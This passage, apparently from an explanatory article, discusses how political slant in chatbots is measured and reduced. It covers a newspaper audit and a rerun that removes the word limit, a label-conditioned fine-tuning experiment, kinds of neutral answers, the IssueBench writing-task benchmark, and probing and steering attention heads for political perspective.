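The percentages imply 30 questions, so a single answer separates Claude from Grok. But the two were not equally balanced, because Claude gave both sides in all its other answers, while Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model.

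The results for Arya and Grok are the most surprising. Gab advertises Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", and Elon Musk promotes Grok as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke", yet both models gave one-sided answers more often for the left than for the right. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or from their outputs. This may be true, but developers can still shift a model to the right, since Graham and colleagues did so to GPT-4.1 with 200 economics lessons. Perhaps xAI and Gab used light methods, or did not train their models on questions like these.

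Grok did take an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's public views. The Decoder reads this as a sign of deliberate intervention on particular topics. One answer is thin evidence for that, but the think tank Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted.

Google's result shows that a developer can get balanced answers from a model even under tight constraints. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and it was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. Schaul notes that many scholars consider neutrality impossible, because a middle position is also a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. But in the original study by the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers, 10,000 Americans rated models' answers and preferred neutral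 ones even to those that matched their own party's views.

### How much did the word limit matter?

OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. A critic of the audit checked this by rerunning it with the instructions removed in steps. These are the shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

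| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun with the same instructions | similar | 38% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Without the instructions or the fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This leaves out questions such as the one on military conquest, where opposing conquest does not show that an assistant leans left, because most Republicans would also reject the supposedly right-leaning answer.

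The rerun makes the 80% figure hard to defend as a description of what ChatGPT users read. But while a lack of space can explain why a model leaves out one side, it can't explain why GPT-5.5 left out the right in 24 of 30 answers and the left in only one. The fringe questions account for some of that imbalance, but probably not all. The word limit seems to have worked like a forced choice between the two sides' arguments. Gemini included both sides in the same 30 words, so the instructions made balance harder but not impossible.

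The unrestricted answers are closer to those in an ordinary chat, but the short ones may be a better guide to products that summarise an issue in two sentences, where a model trained for balance has no room to show it.

### Can labels keep a model from learning a slant?

A developer might also try to stop a model from absorbing the slant of its training examples. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this that keeps the slanted text but tells the model what slant each example has. The model can then associate the slant with the label instead of learning to write that way in general.

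They created 3,240 pairs of political prompts and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the answers, each in one of four editorial styles: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. They then fine-tuned three copies of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B: one on the answers without labels, one on the answers with correct labels, and one on the answers with shuffled labels. The third copy was a control to check whether any extra text in the prompt would help.

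At the test stage, the researchers gave the model a label that had never appeared in training, "UNBIASED". They used Anthropic's 1,350 paired prompts and repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds:

| Model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, no slanted training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted answers, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted answers, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
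| Slanted answers, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The labels made a clear difference only when they were correct, not when they were shuffled. The method could work only if the model had already learned something about unbiased writing and could extend the pattern from four slanted labels to a neutral one.

However, the labels prevented only 15 points of the 32-point drop in even-handedness that slanted training caused. The original Llama was still the most even-handed version, although it also refused most often. The scores may make the method look better than it is, because the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, is closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as evidence of the effect's direction more than its size.

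The experiment also concerns a slant added late, in fine-tuning. To apply the method to leanings from pretraining, a developer would need to label the slant of an enormous number of web documents. Those labels might contain many errors, since Ceron and colleagues' classifiers gave a partisan label to 14% of neutral news articles.

### Three kinds of neutral

Suppose a user asks, "Should our city bring in rent control?" A model that declines to take sides might answer:

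> That's a political question, so I'd rather not give an opinion. I can explain how rent control works if that would help.

A model that presents both sides might answer:

> Supporters say rent control protects tenants from sudden increases. Opponents say it discourages building, which leaves fewer homes to rent.

Bhatia and colleagues' classifier would probably label both answers neutral, and so would many surveys, yet only the second tells the user anything about the dispute. Presenting both sides is also a matter of degree. Here is a third answer:

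> Rent control keeps families in their homes when landlords raise rents sharply. Some property owners object that it reduces their returns.

This mentions an argument from each side, so the Post's method would count it as balanced. But it states the case for rent control as fact and gives opponents a selfish argument instead of their best one.

A model with no internal tilt could give either of the first two answers, but so could a well-trained model with a strong tilt, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from a single reply. The researcher would have to look for a tilt in tasks where the model cannot simply stay neutral. For example, the model could grade many pairs of equally good essays for and against rent control, with the order swapped. If it has no tilt, the two sides should receive the same marks on average. The model could also repeatedly choose one policy for an imaginary city,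 with the wording varied. Without a tilt, it should not consistently favour the same policy.

In the rerun of the Post's audit, a count of one-sided answers would have missed most of the remaining tilt. AI judges looked again at GPT-5.5's answers to the mainstream questions and found at least some preference for the left-leaning arguments in 73% of them, although only 16% left out the right's arguments altogether. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 30% and zero. Some of this preference may come from loaded questions, such as one that set government control of college classes against academic freedom. When the judges instead assessed each answer's overall leaning, they placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, most of them only moderately, and 16% of Claude's.

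Writing tasks are another test of political lean, because a user who asks for a blog post about a policy has not asked for a balanced debate. In 2025, Röttger and other researchers published IssueBench, a set of 2.49 million such requests. They took 3,900 templates, such as a request to write a blog post, and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots, and phrased each issue in neutral, favourable and unfavourable terms. The models they tested often presented only one perspective on an issue, and tended to favour the same one as each other. On the issues the researchers could compare with American opinion, every model was closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

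IssueBench and Anthropic's test could give the same model very different results without either being wrong. Anthropic's paired prompts mostly check whether a model will write in support of the side the user names. A neutrally phrased IssueBench request shows what the model writes when the user names no side. A developer who trained only for good scores on the paired prompts could leave the model's default stance unchanged.

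### Political perspective inside the model

Researchers have also looked for political leanings in a model's internal activity, because a polite answer may not reveal them. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier tokens. As the model processes text, each head outputs a list of numbers called its activation.

In 2025, Kim and colleagues had models write as particular members of the US Congress and trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the activations of individual attention heads. The probes predicted where each politician stood on a standard liberal-to-conservative scale. According to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), Kim and colleagues then changed the activations of such heads while the model was writing, without changing its weights, and this shifted its answers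 along the same scale.

Gurgurov and colleagues found the direction of the push more simply, by averaging a head's activations over each of two opposing classes of examples and subtracting one average from the other. In an invented example, a head outputs only two numbers, which average (0.8, 0.1) on progressive text and (0.2, 0.5) on conservative text. Subtracting the progressive average from the conservative one gives (−0.6, +0.4). Adding half of that to an activation of (0.7, 0.2) turns it into (0.4, 0.4), which is closer to the conservative average. The rest of the model then continues from the altered numbers.

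The researchers first gave seven tuned models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the prompt. Larger models gave more left-libertarian answers in most languages, but often not in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish or Persian. Changing the activations reliably moved the answers towards other positions in the five languages where the researchers tried it, including Turkish and Slovenian.

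Even a perfectly balanced model has to represent the difference between a progressive and a conservative speech in order to write either one. Finding the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to this difference shows that the model can distinguish the two perspectives, and pushing the activations along it shows that the direction affects the answers. Neither result shows which perspective the model favours without that intervention, so the experiments do not establish that the lean was in the attention heads all along and that post-training only covered it up.

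Gurgurov and colleagues show that tuning had not erased either perspective. Complete removal would be an odd goal for a developer, since a model that could no longer represent conservative views could not explain them fairly. It would be more sensible to move the model's default to the middle and keep both perspectives available. Researchers could test whether post-training achieves this by measuring where the activations for the same political questions fall, relative to the averages for the two perspectives, in a base model and in its tuned version. If the answers became neutral while the activations stayed on one side, the training would have changed mainly what the model expresses. Gurgurov and colleagues studied only tuned models, so their results cannot show whether this happens.
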